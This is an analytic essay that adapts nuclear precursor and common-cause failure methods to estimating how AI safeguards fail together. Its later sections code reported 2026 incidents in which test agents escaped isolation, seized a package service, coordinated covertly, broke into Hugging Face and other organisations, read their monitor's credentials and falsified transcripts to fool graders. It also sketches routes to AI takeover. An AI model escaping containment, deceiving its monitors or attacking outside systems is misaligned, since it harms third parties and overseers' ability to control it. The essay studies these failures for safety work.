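Eighteen months later, on 28 March 1979, the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, in another Babcock & Wilcox reactor running at almost full power. The operators made the same mistake about the water level and cut back the emergency cooling. The valve stayed open for more than two hours, and about half the core melted.

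The stuck valve had drained the reactor and misled the people who were supposed to respond. Treating the valve and the operators as independent in an event tree would have meant multiplying two fairly small probabilities, which would have made the accident look very unlikely. But the probability that operators would cut off the cooling, given a valve stuck open, was high at any plant where the instruments could mislead them in the same way.

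The 1977 Davis-Besse event scored 10⁻³, barely enough to qualify as significant, while a 1978 loss of instruments at Rancho Seco in California scored 0.3 and a 1975 cable fire at Browns Ferry in Alabama scored 0.4. An analyst starting with the highest scores would have reached Davis-Besse late. The event was important because someone asking why the operators had turned off the cooling, and whether others would do the same, could have found the shared cause before the accident.

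### Near misses as trials of the remaining safeguards

Every failure of one safeguard is a trial of the next. Suppose an AI developer uses a monitor to review what its agents do and a network barrier to stop data from leaving the company. Its records show fifty occasions on which an agent tried to send data out and the monitor missed it, and the barrier stopped the data every time. By the 3/n rule, the developer can be 95% confident that the barrier fails on fewer than about 6% of the attempts that the monitor misses. (The exact figure is 5.8%.)

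Fifty trials without a failure are enough to rule out strong dependence. If the barrier failed on 30% of the monitor's misses, there would be almost no chance of fifty successes, and if it failed on 10%, the chance would be 0.5%. But a barrier that failed on 5% would pass all fifty about 8% of the time. So if the barrier's average failure rate is 1%, fifty trials can't show that it is as reliable on the monitor's misses as it is on average.

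Near misses don't solve the shortage of data described earlier. If the monitor misses 1% of attempts, fifty misses correspond to about 5,000 attempts. Applying the 3/n rule to all 5,000 gives an upper limit of 0.06% on the chance that both safeguards fail, and multiplying the monitor's 1% by the barrier's 6% limit gives the same result. The advantage of near misses is that a developer can more easily keep a list of fifty misses than count 5,000 attempts, most of which it may never have recognised as attempts.

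The developer can also create trials on purpose by sending the barrier attempts that the monitor missed. This measures the probability that the barrier fails when the monitor has failed. Turning off the monitor and sending ordinary attempts would instead measure the barrier's marginal failure probability. The two can differ because the attempts that the monitor misses may be harder to detect for reasons that also affect the barrier.

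A list of near misses can exaggerate how well the last safeguard works, because it leaves out events in which that safeguard failed. The NRC leaves Three Mile Island off its list of significant precursors because the core was damaged. Anyone who used that list to estimate how often the last safeguard held would find that it always did. A fair record of trials must include the accidents, which with AI may be double failures that nobody noticed.

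A third safeguard can make these double failures visible. In February 1983, both breakers that should have automatically shut down a reactor at Salem, New Jersey, failed to open because the same mechanism had jammed in each. An operator shut the reactor down by hand seconds later, and the same thing happened again within days. Because an operator stepped in, these joint failures were recorded as precursors instead of accidents.

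Records can also omit single failures. The NRC points out that plants don't usually have to report the failure of one set of equipment when another set does the same job, so analysts may not learn about it. Unlike leaving out accidents, leaving out these cases makes safeguards look more likely to fail together. If the developer recorded only ten of its monitor's fifty misses but all of the barrier's failures, it would overestimate the conditional failure probability fivefold.

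Even a complete record covers only the demands that occurred, so fifty transfers by agents that had misunderstood their instructions are weak evidence about an agent that is trying to get past the barrier.

### The circularity in the scores

It is tempting to treat the scores themselves as measurements of dependence. Suppose the monitor misses an agent's attempt to send data out, and the developer wants to know how likely the attempt was to succeed and continue. Two safeguards remain. The barrier fails 2% of the time, and a command to shut the agent down fails 5% of the time. If they fail independently, the score is

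0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001

But an agent that gets through the barrier might then be running on an outside machine that the shutdown command can't reach. If the shutdown fails 30% of the time once the barrier has failed, the score is

0.02 × 0.30 = 0.006

Both calculations describe the same event, and nothing that happened during it favours 5% over 30% or the reverse. A developer that scored a hundred such events at 0.001 each would learn nothing from the scores about whether its safeguards are independent, because it assumed independence when it calculated them.

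Collecting more near misses is a slow way to test the assumption, because a near miss tests the shutdown command only when the barrier fails, which happens 2% of the time. Twenty near misses would test the command 0.4 times on average, and testing it ten times would take about 500 near misses.

Assuming independence can also affect which events people study. If the two remaining safeguards failed with probabilities of 0.001 and 0.0005, the score under independence would be 5 × 10⁻⁷, which is below the NRC's threshold of 10⁻⁶ for broken equipment. If the second failed 30% of the time when the first did, the score would be 3 × 10⁻⁴, high enough for an "important" precursor. An organisation that assumes independence could therefore drop the events that would have shown the assumption was wrong.

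The NRC avoids part of this problem because its plant models estimate common-cause failure from component records like those in the previous section. Analysts have less evidence about dependence between unlike safeguards, such as a valve and the people watching it, the kind of dependence that mattered at Three Mile Island. Since AI safeguards are mostly unlike one another, a developer's scores would depend much more heavily on its assumptions about dependence.

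### Adding scores to estimate how often accidents happen

If every near miss has a probability of having become an accident, it seems reasonable to estimate the accident rate by adding up these probabilities and dividing by the years of operation. *Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents* (Minarick and Kukielka, 1982), the programme's first report, used precursors from 1969 to 1979 to estimate between 1.7 and 4.5 severe accidents per thousand reactor-years. The Reactor Safety Study had estimated about 0.05 core melts per thousand reactor-years.

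American plants have since run for more than 4,000 reactor-years. At the rates estimated in 1982, they would have had about 7 to 18 severe accidents, but they have had none. Plants became safer after Three Mile Island, so the clean record does not prove that the estimate was wrong for the 1970s.

Statisticians disputed how to make such estimates in papers including Cooke and Goossens's *The Accident Sequence Precursor Methodology for the European Post-Seveso Era* (1990), Bier's *Statistical Methods for the Use of Accident Precursor Data in Estimating the Frequency of Rare Events* (1993) and Abramson's *Precursor Estimates of Core Damage Frequency* (1994). A central difficulty is double counting. For example, suppose a plant's safeguards face 1,000 demands. Safeguard A fails on 2% of them, and safeguard B, which operates only when A has failed, fails 5% of the time. This would produce one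 accident on average.

| What happened | Expected number | Score for each | Sum of scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| A worked | 980 | 0.001 | 0.98 |
| A failed, B worked | 19 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Both failed | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| All demands | 1,000 | | 2.93 |

Each row alone gives a good estimate of one accident. Adding the rows together gives nearly three, because each measures the same risk at a different stage. Every additional safeguard in the sequence would add another row and increase the error.

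The NRC's rules remove most of this error in the example. Its threshold screens out demands on which everything worked, and its list of precursors leaves out actual accidents. What remains is the middle row, at 0.95. But the programme also scores equipment found broken when no demand occurred, which counts some of the risk again. Suppose a safeguard breaks for a month, there is a 4% chance of a demand in that month, and the remaining safeguard fails 5% of the time. The chance of an accident is 0.04 × 0.05, or 0.2%. If no demand comes, analysts score the broken safeguard at 0.002. If one does, they score the event at 0.05, because the NRC uses the higher of the two possible scores. The average score is

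0.96 × 0.002 + 0.04 × 0.05 = 0.0039

which is about twice the true risk.

A sum of scores can also depend on very few events. According to Hunter, the two most serious precursors of 2015–2024 account for about 65% of the risk from all 74. If one of them had not happened, the total would have been much lower, even though the plants were the same. The NRC still publishes a yearly total, which it calls an index, and uses it to look for trends.

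Johnson and Rasmuson (1996), in *The US NRC's Accident Sequence Precursor Program*, proposed a Bayesian approach in which precursors update a prior estimate of accident frequency. This makes the prior assumptions explicit and keeps a few high scores from determining the answer. But if the prior estimate comes from the same plant models as the scores, an error about dependence in those models affects both, so their agreement would not be reassuring.

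A developer estimating dependence between AI safeguards can mostly avoid this dispute by using the counts in the table without the scores. B also failed in one of A's 20 failures, so the developer can calculate the conditional failure probability, 5%, instead of assuming it.

### Connecting ordinary and accident conditions

Engineers usually have too few such counts, and most of what they know about a safeguard comes from routine tests. A pump may start reliably in monthly tests and fail more often during an accident, when the room is hot or the power supply unstable. The test results are still evidence of how the pump would perform in an accident, since a badly maintained pump is likely to do poorly in both.

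Yi and Bier (1998), in *An Application of Copulas to Accident Precursor Analysis*, represented this connection with a copula, a function that combines separate probability distributions into a joint one. They treated a safety system's failure probabilities in normal and in accident conditions as two unknown quantities, and used the copula to link an analyst's beliefs about them. Its value C(u, v) is the probability that one quantity falls in the lowest fraction u of its distribution while the other falls in the lowest fraction v of its own. If the quantities are independent, C(u, v) is u × v. The analyst can therefore choose a distribution for each quantity separately, then choose how strongly to link them.

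Suppose a developer thinks a monitor is equally likely to miss 1% or 10% of harmful actions in ordinary tests, and equally likely to miss 2% or 40% of harmful actions that have already got past another safeguard. Before any testing, the expected miss rate on those harder actions is 21%. The developer then runs enough ordinary tests to establish that the ordinary miss rate is 1%.

| Link between the two miss rates | C(0.5, 0.5) | Expected miss rate on actions that passed the other safeguard |
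|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 21% |
| 90% chance that both are low or both are high | 0.45 | 5.8% |
| Certain to be both low or both high | 0.5 | 2% |

The figure in the middle row combines a 90% chance of a 2% miss rate with a 10% chance of a 40% miss rate. The same test results support an estimate anywhere from 2% to 21%, depending on how strongly the developer believes that performance on ordinary cases carries over to hard ones. The developer has to supply that belief, and using a copula requires them to state it. Someone who instead uses the ordinary miss rate for every situation assumes the strongest possible link, perhaps without realising it, and also assumes that hard cases are no harder than ordinary ones.

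Real cases in which one safeguard failed and the monitor then had to act provide direct evidence about the second miss rate. Even a few such cases could matter more than thousands more ordinary tests, because ordinary tests cannot lower the estimate below the limit set by the assumed link.

### What the method needs that AI developers don't have

Above all, AI developers lack an agreed event tree. According to Coyne, the NRC maintains 67 models covering every operating US plant, which follow standard conventions for event trees and include estimates of common-cause failure. The NRC compares these models with the plant owners' own where it can, and owners have 30 days to comment on the analysis of a precursor at their plant. Analysts can disagree about a probability, but they agree on what core damage is and mostly agree on how a plant can reach it.

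No such agreement exists about how a misbehaving AI system would cause a catastrophe. One analyst might draw a tree in which an agent has to get past a monitor, a network barrier and a shutdown command. Another might add a branch for the 1% of cases in which the agent has already copied itself to an outside machine, which makes the barrier and the command irrelevant. That branch alone would raise the score in the earlier example from 0.001 to about 0.011. Measuring the barrier and the command more accurately would not settle the disagreement, since most of the estimated risk would now come from cases where neither matters.

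Developers could use the method for narrower outcomes, such as an agent sending confidential data outside the company. This event is clearly defined, the safeguards against it are known, and the developer can test many of them on attempts that got past the others. The score would estimate the chance of a leak. A leak would lead to a catastrophe only through further steps that nobody has observed, and the developer should report its estimate of those steps separately so readers can see which part comes from data.

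Near misses can also improve the tree, as the 1978 committee hoped when it worried that the Reactor Safety Study had missed some kinds of accident. The NRC revises its plant models using what analysts learn from precursors, including unexpected interactions between components. An AI developer investigating how an agent got past its monitor might discover a route missing from the tree, or find that the monitor and the barrier relied on the same list of approved addresses. Either finding would be useful even before the developer had enough cases to calculate a probability.

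## Coding AI incidents in which several safeguards failed

AI developers have no agreed event tree, but they can still record real failures in a consistent form. If a coder records which safeguards faced each demand and which failed, the records from several incidents can be combined to estimate the conditional failure probability. Companies' own reports rarely give this information directly because they describe events in chronological order.

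### A procedure for coding an incident

The coder first identifies the demand, which is what the AI system did that a safeguard was meant to prevent, detect or stop. The coder also decides which outcome would count as the accident. A break-in at another company counts as an accident in a study of how often break-ins happen, but as a near miss in a study of catastrophes. A long incident usually contains several demands, which the coder should separate wherever the safeguards had a new chance to act.

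The next step is to list every safeguard that should have acted, using the developer's plans from before the incident. A list based on accounts of the incident will overrepresent failures, because such accounts tend to omit safeguards that worked unnoticed. It may also include measures the developer added only afterwards. Detecting a problem and deciding to act on it need separate entries, since an alarm can work and still be ignored.

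Each safeguard then gets one of four marks:

- Failed: it was active and faced the demand, but did not do its job in time.
- Switched off: people had disabled it, or had chosen not to apply it to this system.
- Untested: it was in place, but the demand never reached it.
- Held: it faced the demand and did its job in time.

The coder also records shared causes, meaning any component, credential, decision or mistaken belief that contributed to more than one failure. Last, the coder records how the event ended. If nobody knows why it ended, the coder should say so rather than credit a safeguard.

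Two people should code each incident separately. If they disagree, they can divide the mark between their two codes, as plant analysts do with impact vectors. To estimate how often safeguard B fails when A has failed, the analyst counts only the demands on which A failed and B either failed or held, which leaves out cases where B was untested. Safeguards that were switched off are harder to handle, as the July 2026 incident at OpenAI shows.

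### How OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI published a technical report in August. On the same day, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) described what the agents had done and why. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI and read about 1,300 transcripts, mostly with the help of AI. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. Their investigation did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, and OpenAI's own account is almost the only evidence on that.

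The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, in which each one had to break into a program through a specified weakness and retrieve a hidden string. OpenAI ran the test without the classifiers that block hacking requests to its commercial models, because it wanted to measure everything the models could do. For safety, it relied on isolating the agents, which had no direct internet access and fetched software through an internal package service.

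Agents had been leaving each other notes on that service since May. By 26 May some had reached the internet through it, and an internal team noticed. On 26 June agents took administrator control of the service. A security monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run, but on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop it. On 4 July heavy traffic from the agents knocked the service out. Responders investigating the outage found the takeover, took the service offline, rebuilt it and blocked the weaknesses they knew about. Cyber testing resumed on 7 July.

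Within hours of midnight on 8 July, agents were back on the internet through the rebuilt service, and by that evening they had a new message board. About 1,200 agents used it to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. They used login credentials that people had left exposed online and weaknesses in Hugging Face's systems to run commands on 41 production servers and copy four private code repositories.

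Wijk and colleagues found that most of these agents were looking for information about how OpenAI scored the test. Many had impossible tasks. They had already worked out how to produce the hidden strings without solving anything, but they assumed in their reasoning that a scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI used no such check.

At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at once. The investigators think an outside process killed them, but don't know which one. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July and announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI linked the break-in to its own agents on 20 July, after an alert the day before about agents attacking OpenAI's systems.

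### Marking the safeguards

The incident includes at least three demands. The production safeguards here are classifiers, protective instructions given to commercial models, and a second model that reviews risky actions.

| Safeguard | 26 June–5 July: takeover of the package service | 8–13 July: attack on Hugging Face | 19 July: attack on OpenAI's systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training the model to stay within its task | Failed | Failed | Failed |
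| Isolation of the test environment | Failed | Failed | Failed |
| Three production safeguards | Switched off | Switched off | Switched off |
| Security monitoring | Held | Failed | Held |
| Decision to stop the run | Failed | Untested | Held |
| Hugging Face's access controls | | Failed | |
| Hugging Face's containment | | Held | |

Some of these marks are debatable. Training did restrain a few agents. One declined to join the attack. Another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to a dataset, and the agent that had proposed it dropped the idea. But no agent alerted a human, and a search of the transcripts found only three to six that considered doing so.

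Security monitoring failed during the attack on Hugging Face. Agents first ran commands on a Hugging Face server on the afternoon of 11 July, but the alert that led OpenAI to them came almost eight days later. During those days nobody at OpenAI knew there was a run to stop, so the decision to stop it is untested. Marking that decision as failed would count the monitoring failure twice.

Hugging Face's containment worked if the accident is defined as an attacker gaining lasting control, but failed if it is defined as any access to the company's production servers, because it came too late to prevent that.

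The marks give a first estimate of what happened after isolation failed. Monitoring then failed on one of three demands, and when it did raise an alarm, the decision to stop failed on one of two. The chance that nobody stops the agents in time is therefore

1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 2/3

Three related demands at one company are far too few for a reliable estimate. Still, a developer that multiplied small failure rates for its alarm and its response team would have expected a joint failure rate much lower than two thirds.

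### What coupled the failures

OpenAI's isolation had to keep the agents off the internet and away from each other. These two seemingly separate safeguards both depended on the package service, which the agents used to reach the internet and leave each other messages. OpenAI had also given many agents the same credential for the service, which let them write notes there without exploiting any weakness. They later used the credential to gain administrator control.

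After 5 July OpenAI removed the shared credential from new runs, but the agents still found each other through the service within days. A coder who had recorded only the credential as the shared cause would have expected its removal to work. OpenAI eventually cut off its research environment from the service.

The failure of isolation in May probably also weakened another safeguard, the model's training, before July. OpenAI reports that the research model behind most of the attack trained while agents could already use the message board and reach the internet. Training sometimes rewarded agents for probing their surroundings when the proper tools didn't work, and this behaviour became more common during one of the training runs. Someone who coded only the July events would miss this connection.

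On 19 July agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the tool that was monitoring them. They did so more than two and a half hours after the tool had raised its alert, so this access can't have caused monitoring to miss the attack on Hugging Face. But responders began stopping the runs almost three hours later, and in the meantime the agents could have tried to stop the tool from detecting their activity. The access should be recorded as a shared cause of failure that could have operated but apparently did not.

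The purpose of the run probably contributed too. OpenAI switched off the classifiers because the run was a hacking test. The on-call staff may have let it continue on 27 June because an alarm about hacking looks normal during such a test, but OpenAI does not give their reason.

The agents' own failures were also strongly related. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so the 700 that attacked Hugging Face were fewer than 4% of them. Of the 533 on the message board at the height of the attack, more than 90% joined. Some of that difference comes from the tasks, because agents with impossible tasks were more likely to look for help and find the board. The rest probably comes from agents influencing each other, since they often explained their decision by pointing out that others were already taking part. Treating the 700 as independent trials of the model's training would make an estimate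 far too confident.

### Falsified transcripts

The agents also tried to alter the records of what they had done. They developed a way to make a transcript show one command while the computer ran another, and shared it on the message board. Wijk and colleagues found this technique in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those they read. All the cases they found were small and obvious tests, but they could not rule out subtler ones.

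OpenAI states that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors read. Yet the investigators found altered output in transcripts OpenAI had given them. Both can be true if the graders and monitors read a different record, so a coder should note which record each safeguard uses. One alteration can fool a monitor, a grader and a human investigator if they all read the same transcript.

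In this case the transcripts still contained the steps the agents took to set up the deception, and their reasoning, which discussed it openly. This evidence survived because the agents were trying to fool an automated scorer and, as far as the investigators found, reasoned very little about how to avoid being noticed by people. It might not survive in an incident where the agents were trying to mislead the investigators.

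The investigation was itself coupled to the attack, because GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part, did most of the reading for Wijk and colleagues. They noticed no lies in its analysis, but said they were not confident they would have caught any.

### How to count safeguards that were switched off

In the attack on Hugging Face, five safeguards were active and called on to work, and four failed. Also counting the three production safeguards as failures raises the overall failure rate only slightly, from 80% to 88% (seven of eight), but it can completely change the estimate for any single safeguard.

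If switched-off safeguards don't count, the three demands provide no evidence about how often the classifiers fail when isolation has failed. If they count as failures, the classifiers failed on all three. An analyst who represents initial ignorance by adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the data would estimate a failure rate of 50% in the first case and 80% in the second.

With more incidents it becomes clearer that the two counts answer different questions. Suppose isolation fails on 20 demands. The classifiers are off on 12 of them, and on the other eight they miss the activity twice. Their conditional failure probability when active is 2/8, or 25%. The chance that they give no protection is 14/20, or 70%, which the analyst can split into its sources:

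0.6 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.7

The 25% measures how well the classifiers perform on hard cases, and the 70% measures the developer's overall exposure. Perfect classifiers would lower the 70% only to 60%, because most of the exposure comes from the decision to turn them off. Nuclear analysts would model that decision separately, as they do a power supply shared by several pumps. The decision removed three safeguards at once, for exactly the runs in which the agents had been told to hack.

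### Whether the production safeguards would have worked

OpenAI argues, based on tests it ran afterwards, that the safeguards on its commercial products would have detected the incident. Its classifiers would have flagged the agents' work on ExploitGym as unsafe, and its reviewing model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each transcript that OpenAI tested. With the instructions and software it uses for its commercial coding agent, the tendency to break into infrastructure outside the task could also fall to less than 1% of its earlier level.

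Running a safeguard on stored records is much better than guessing, but these results are weaker evidence than the claim suggests. The classifiers would flag ExploitGym because the test itself consists of hacking, and OpenAI turned them off because they would have blocked it. The results therefore don't show that the classifiers can tell an agent that is escaping from one that is doing its assigned task.

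The reviewing model's result is more relevant, but stopping most attempts may not be enough when hundreds of agents share what they learn. Suppose the reviewer stops 90% of attempts at some step, and 20 agents try it independently. The chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%, and that agent can post the result for the others. The blocked attempts would also give staff many warnings, but staff may not act on them. On 27 June, they had a warning and let the run continue.

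OpenAI also says that it has since begun monitoring agents' reasoning, and that this would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. Staff now have instructions to pause a run if they can't show within 30 minutes that an alert is false. If staff follow these instructions, they directly address the June failure.

Replaying old transcripts can't show how the agents would have adapted to active safeguards. Wijk and colleagues report that the agents reasoned very often about getting past automated security checks at both companies. With a reviewer in place, some would probably have looked for ways around it. The production safeguards should therefore stay marked as switched off. The replay results should be recorded beside them as evidence of their miss rate against agents that were not trying to avoid them.

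### "More than 50% of the way" and a precursor score

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, later wrote in a personal essay that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the incident felt "more than 50% of the way" to a full AI takeover. She was judging how far the agents had moved along a scale of severity that includes how many cooperated, how ambitious they were and how much they deceived. Her figure is therefore not a precursor score, which would be a probability.

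To calculate one, an analyst would need the remaining steps. Cotra describes a route in which agents set up a hidden deployment inside an AI company, compromise the systems meant to find it, win over later models, and gradually gain control as the company hands over more of its work. An analyst could treat these as four steps, all of which must succeed.

| Assumption about the four remaining steps | Probability of a takeover |
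|---|---|
| Each has a 10% chance, independently | 0.01% |
| The first has a 10% chance, and each later one 80% once the previous step has succeeded | 5.1% |
| Each has a 50% chance, independently | 6.3% |

These numbers are all invented. They illustrate that scores for incidents described as "halfway there" can differ by a factor of 600, and that the dependence between the steps can matter as much as how hard each step is. The first two rows both start from 10%.

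A strict score for the July incident might be lower than any of these, because the agents were trying to cheat on a test and showed no interest in a lasting hidden presence. Cotra worries that agents with the same abilities could have had such an aim, and she expects that frontier agents will probably be able to set up a hidden deployment within six months. Her judgement is therefore mostly a forecast about the next incident. A developer can use it to decide which incidents to investigate first, as the 1977 event at Davis-Besse deserved more attention than its score suggested. But the developer can't add it to a sum of scores or use it to estimate a joint failure probability.

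### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. The earliest dated from April. The tests ran in an environment belonging to Irregular, an outside testing company. A misunderstanding between the two companies had left that environment connected to the internet.

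Isolation failed, the classifiers and the usual monitoring were switched off, and the defences of all three organisations failed. The two organisations that Anthropic could reach hadn't noticed. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software registry. The registry removed it automatically after about an hour, but 15 systems had already run it.

The models' own restraint failed in all six runs, under the rule that a safeguard has to act in time. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real and carried on. In another, Claude Mythos 5 considered that possibility, reasoned that it must still be in a simulation, and went ahead. In the sixth, a newer research model stopped when it concluded that the target was real, but it had already broken in.

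That record is almost no help in estimating how often a model's restraint fails when isolation has failed, because Anthropic found the six runs by looking for attacks. It leaves out runs in which a model could reach the internet but did not attack anything. Six attacks in 60 runs with an open connection would be a 10% failure rate, and six in 60,000 would be 0.01%. Anthropic reports how many runs it reviewed, but not how many had an open connection.

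The failures had a clear shared cause, the false belief that the environment was sealed. Anthropic and its partner believed this, so neither watched the environment closely. The models were told the same thing in the prompt, so they treated real companies as part of the exercise. Anthropic says that the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the behaviour, but it describes no test of this, so those safeguards stay marked as switched off.

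### The UK institute's 122 runs

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had an incident between 25 and 28 July. Unlike in the other cases, the total number of runs is known: AISI ran a cyber test 122 times, and in ten of those runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions and contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

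Scientific American reports that AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so they did not break out of anything. This means isolation was switched off, and AISI had also disabled the cyber classifiers on at least one of the models. The remaining safeguard was the models' own restraint, which failed in 10 of 122 runs (8%). If the runs were independent, the 95% range would be roughly 4% to 15%.

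The seven models tested differed widely. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run, so Mythos 5 accounted for nine of the ten runs with such actions. If the models had shared the runs equally, Mythos 5 would have had about 17 runs and failed in about half of them, so the 8% average is a poor guide for a developer using that model.

The runs also tested the defences of the people and organisations that the agents targeted. The technical paper, which Willison (2026) quotes, describes the attempts as unsuccessful and reports no known harm. In one case, the maintainer of a software project rejected code that an agent had submitted. Ten runs with no successful attack give a 95% upper limit of 26% on the chance that such defences fail once a model has misbehaved. Counting all 19 actions as separate trials would lower the limit to 15%, but several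 came from the same run, and some, such as leaving behind accounts that later agents could use, weren't attacks on anyone's defences.

| | OpenAI, 8–13 July | Anthropic, from April | AISI, 25–28 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation from the internet | Failed | Failed | Switched off |
| The model's restraint | Failed in about 700 agents | Failed in 6 known runs | Failed in 10 runs |
| Defences of the targets | Failed | Failed | Held |
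| Runs | Tens of thousands | 141,006 reviewed | 122 |

Anthropic's six runs were one in 23,500 of those reviewed, a rate about 1,900 times lower than AISI's. The difference doesn't reliably measure how much safer Anthropic's tests were, because all of AISI's agents had internet access and most of Anthropic's may have had none.

### Larger collections of incidents

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which an agent knowingly acted against its user's intentions. METR began the collection for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), an assessment in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. Eighteen cases come from METR's own tests, 24 from public documents, and two from companies that shared them anonymously. An AI grader scores each case for overreach (how far the agent went beyond its task) and for deception. The tiers depend on how much oversight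 would have been needed to catch or stop the agent, so they are a useful addition to the coding procedure.

METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught all 44 incidents, because no agent had effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence. Monitoring was often absent, however, so this report does not code them as 44 cases in which monitoring held. The list also can't include incidents that nobody caught, and METR acknowledges that there may be much worse cases that companies missed or did not report. The altered transcripts at OpenAI are a reason to recheck METR's conclusion, even though the alterations were small.

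The 44 cases can't supply a rate either, because METR found more than 100 cheating solutions in its own tests and included the ones it found most interesting. The Loss of Control Observatory, which collects complaints from AI users on X, has a similar problem. It counted more than 300 cases in July, almost twice as many as in June, according to AInauten's *Sharp rise in incidents of AI escaping users’ control, research finds*. Agents may have misbehaved more often, but more people were also using them, and the news from OpenAI may have made users more likely to post. General incident databases have even less detail. OECD's automatically written entry, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), classifies the case as an incident or a hazard, a label that doesn't identify which safeguards failed.

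### Who has to report near misses

Unlike American nuclear plants, AI developers have no general duty to report near misses. In the European Union, Article 55 of the AI Act requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. The Act defines a serious incident as one that has led to harm, such as a death or serious damage to property, so an attempt that the last safeguard stopped would normally not count.

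The duty may not cover models that a company uses only internally. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, it applies once a model is on the market, and the research model that did most of the work in the July breach was never on the market. GPT-5.6 Sol was, so the duty might still apply to its part. But the gap is a serious problem for estimating dependence, because developers test their newest models internally with safeguards switched off, and all three of the 2026 incidents above happened in tests.

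METR has called for companies to log such incidents systematically and for independent researchers to investigate the worst ones. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, it wants investigators to establish which safeguards were active, which is the information the coding procedure needs. So far, such investigations depend on companies inviting them. Wijk and colleagues admit that they worried about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, although they stand by their conclusions.

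Publishing clean results would also help. METR (2026) made an initial scan of its own tests and found no evidence that agents had hacked anyone outside, but the announcement did not include the number of runs or a list of the active safeguards. With that information, an analyst could have used the result as a trial. Companies could publish both for every set of tests, along with the marks for each safeguard, without releasing transcripts or describing weaknesses that an attacker could use.

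## Measuring dependence by testing safeguards on the same cases

Incident reports seldom include the number of demands the safeguards faced, and the person coding the reports can't choose which safeguards were active. A tester can control both by running every safeguard on the same set of cases, then count how often two of them fail on the same case. Engineers began using this method in the 1980s to test whether separately written versions of a program fail independently.

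### Twenty-seven versions of one program

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested 27 programs that students at two American universities had written from one specification. Each program had to decide from simulated radar readings whether to launch an interceptor at a missile, and had to pass 200 random tests before being included in the experiment. Knight and Leveson compared the programs' answers on a million test cases with those of a 28th program that had already survived several million tests.

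Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. If their failures had been independent, we would expect two or more programs to fail on the same case roughly 130 times, given how often each one failed. This happened 1,255 times, and on two cases eight programs failed at once.

Their counts also give the conditional failure probability. A program picked at random failed on about 0.07% of cases. When one program failed, another picked at random failed on the same case about 1.8% of the time, 26 times as often. Even so, a second program would have been right in 98% of the cases where the first failed.

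Two mistakes in the programs show why testers should count joint failures and not just shared mistakes. Four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is as good as comparing the angles, which goes wrong when the computer rounds the numbers. The mistake made each of their programs fail between 71 and 206 times, but it made more than one program fail on the same case only eight times. Two programs did not handle one of the ways in which three points can lie on a straight line, which made the first fail 37 times and the second 231 times. The second failed every time the first did, so its conditional failure probability for this mistake was 100%, but the first program's was only 16%.

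Knight and Leveson cautioned that their result might not extend to other programs, and they did not conclude that writing several versions is useless. Their programs were only 327 to 1,004 lines long, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. Supporters of the method criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some critics had misdescribed it.

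### Why separate designs fail together

Littlewood and Strigini's explanation for such failures, as described earlier, is that some cases are harder than others. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already put this idea into mathematical form. Imagine everyone who could have written the program. For each case x, let θ(x) be the fraction of them whose program would fail on it. This is the difficulty of the case. A program picked at random then has a failure probability of

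p = average of θ(x) over all cases

Now pick two programs separately. On a particular case x, the choice of the first has no influence on the choice of the second, so both fail with probability θ(x)². Averaging over the cases gives

joint = average of θ(x)² = p² + variance of θ

The last step uses the definition of variance, the average of the squares minus the square of the average. A variance can't be negative, so the joint failure probability is at least p², and it equals p² only if every case is equally difficult.

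Suppose that half of all cases defeat 19% of designs and the other half defeat 1%. The average failure probability is 10%, and independence predicts a joint failure probability of 1%. The actual figure is

0.5 × 0.19² + 0.5 × 0.01² = 0.0181

or 1.8%. When one design fails, there is a 95% chance that the case was one of the hard ones, which is why the second design's failure probability rises from 10% to 18%.

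The gap widens as a developer adds safeguards. The table below compares this example with one in which each safeguard still fails 10% of the time, but difficulty is more concentrated. In the second example, a fifth of the cases each defeat half of all designs, and the rest defeat none.

| Safeguards that must all fail | Independence | Half the cases at 19%, half at 1% | A fifth of the cases at 50%, the rest at 0 |
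|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1% | 1.8% | 5% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 0.34% | 2.5% |
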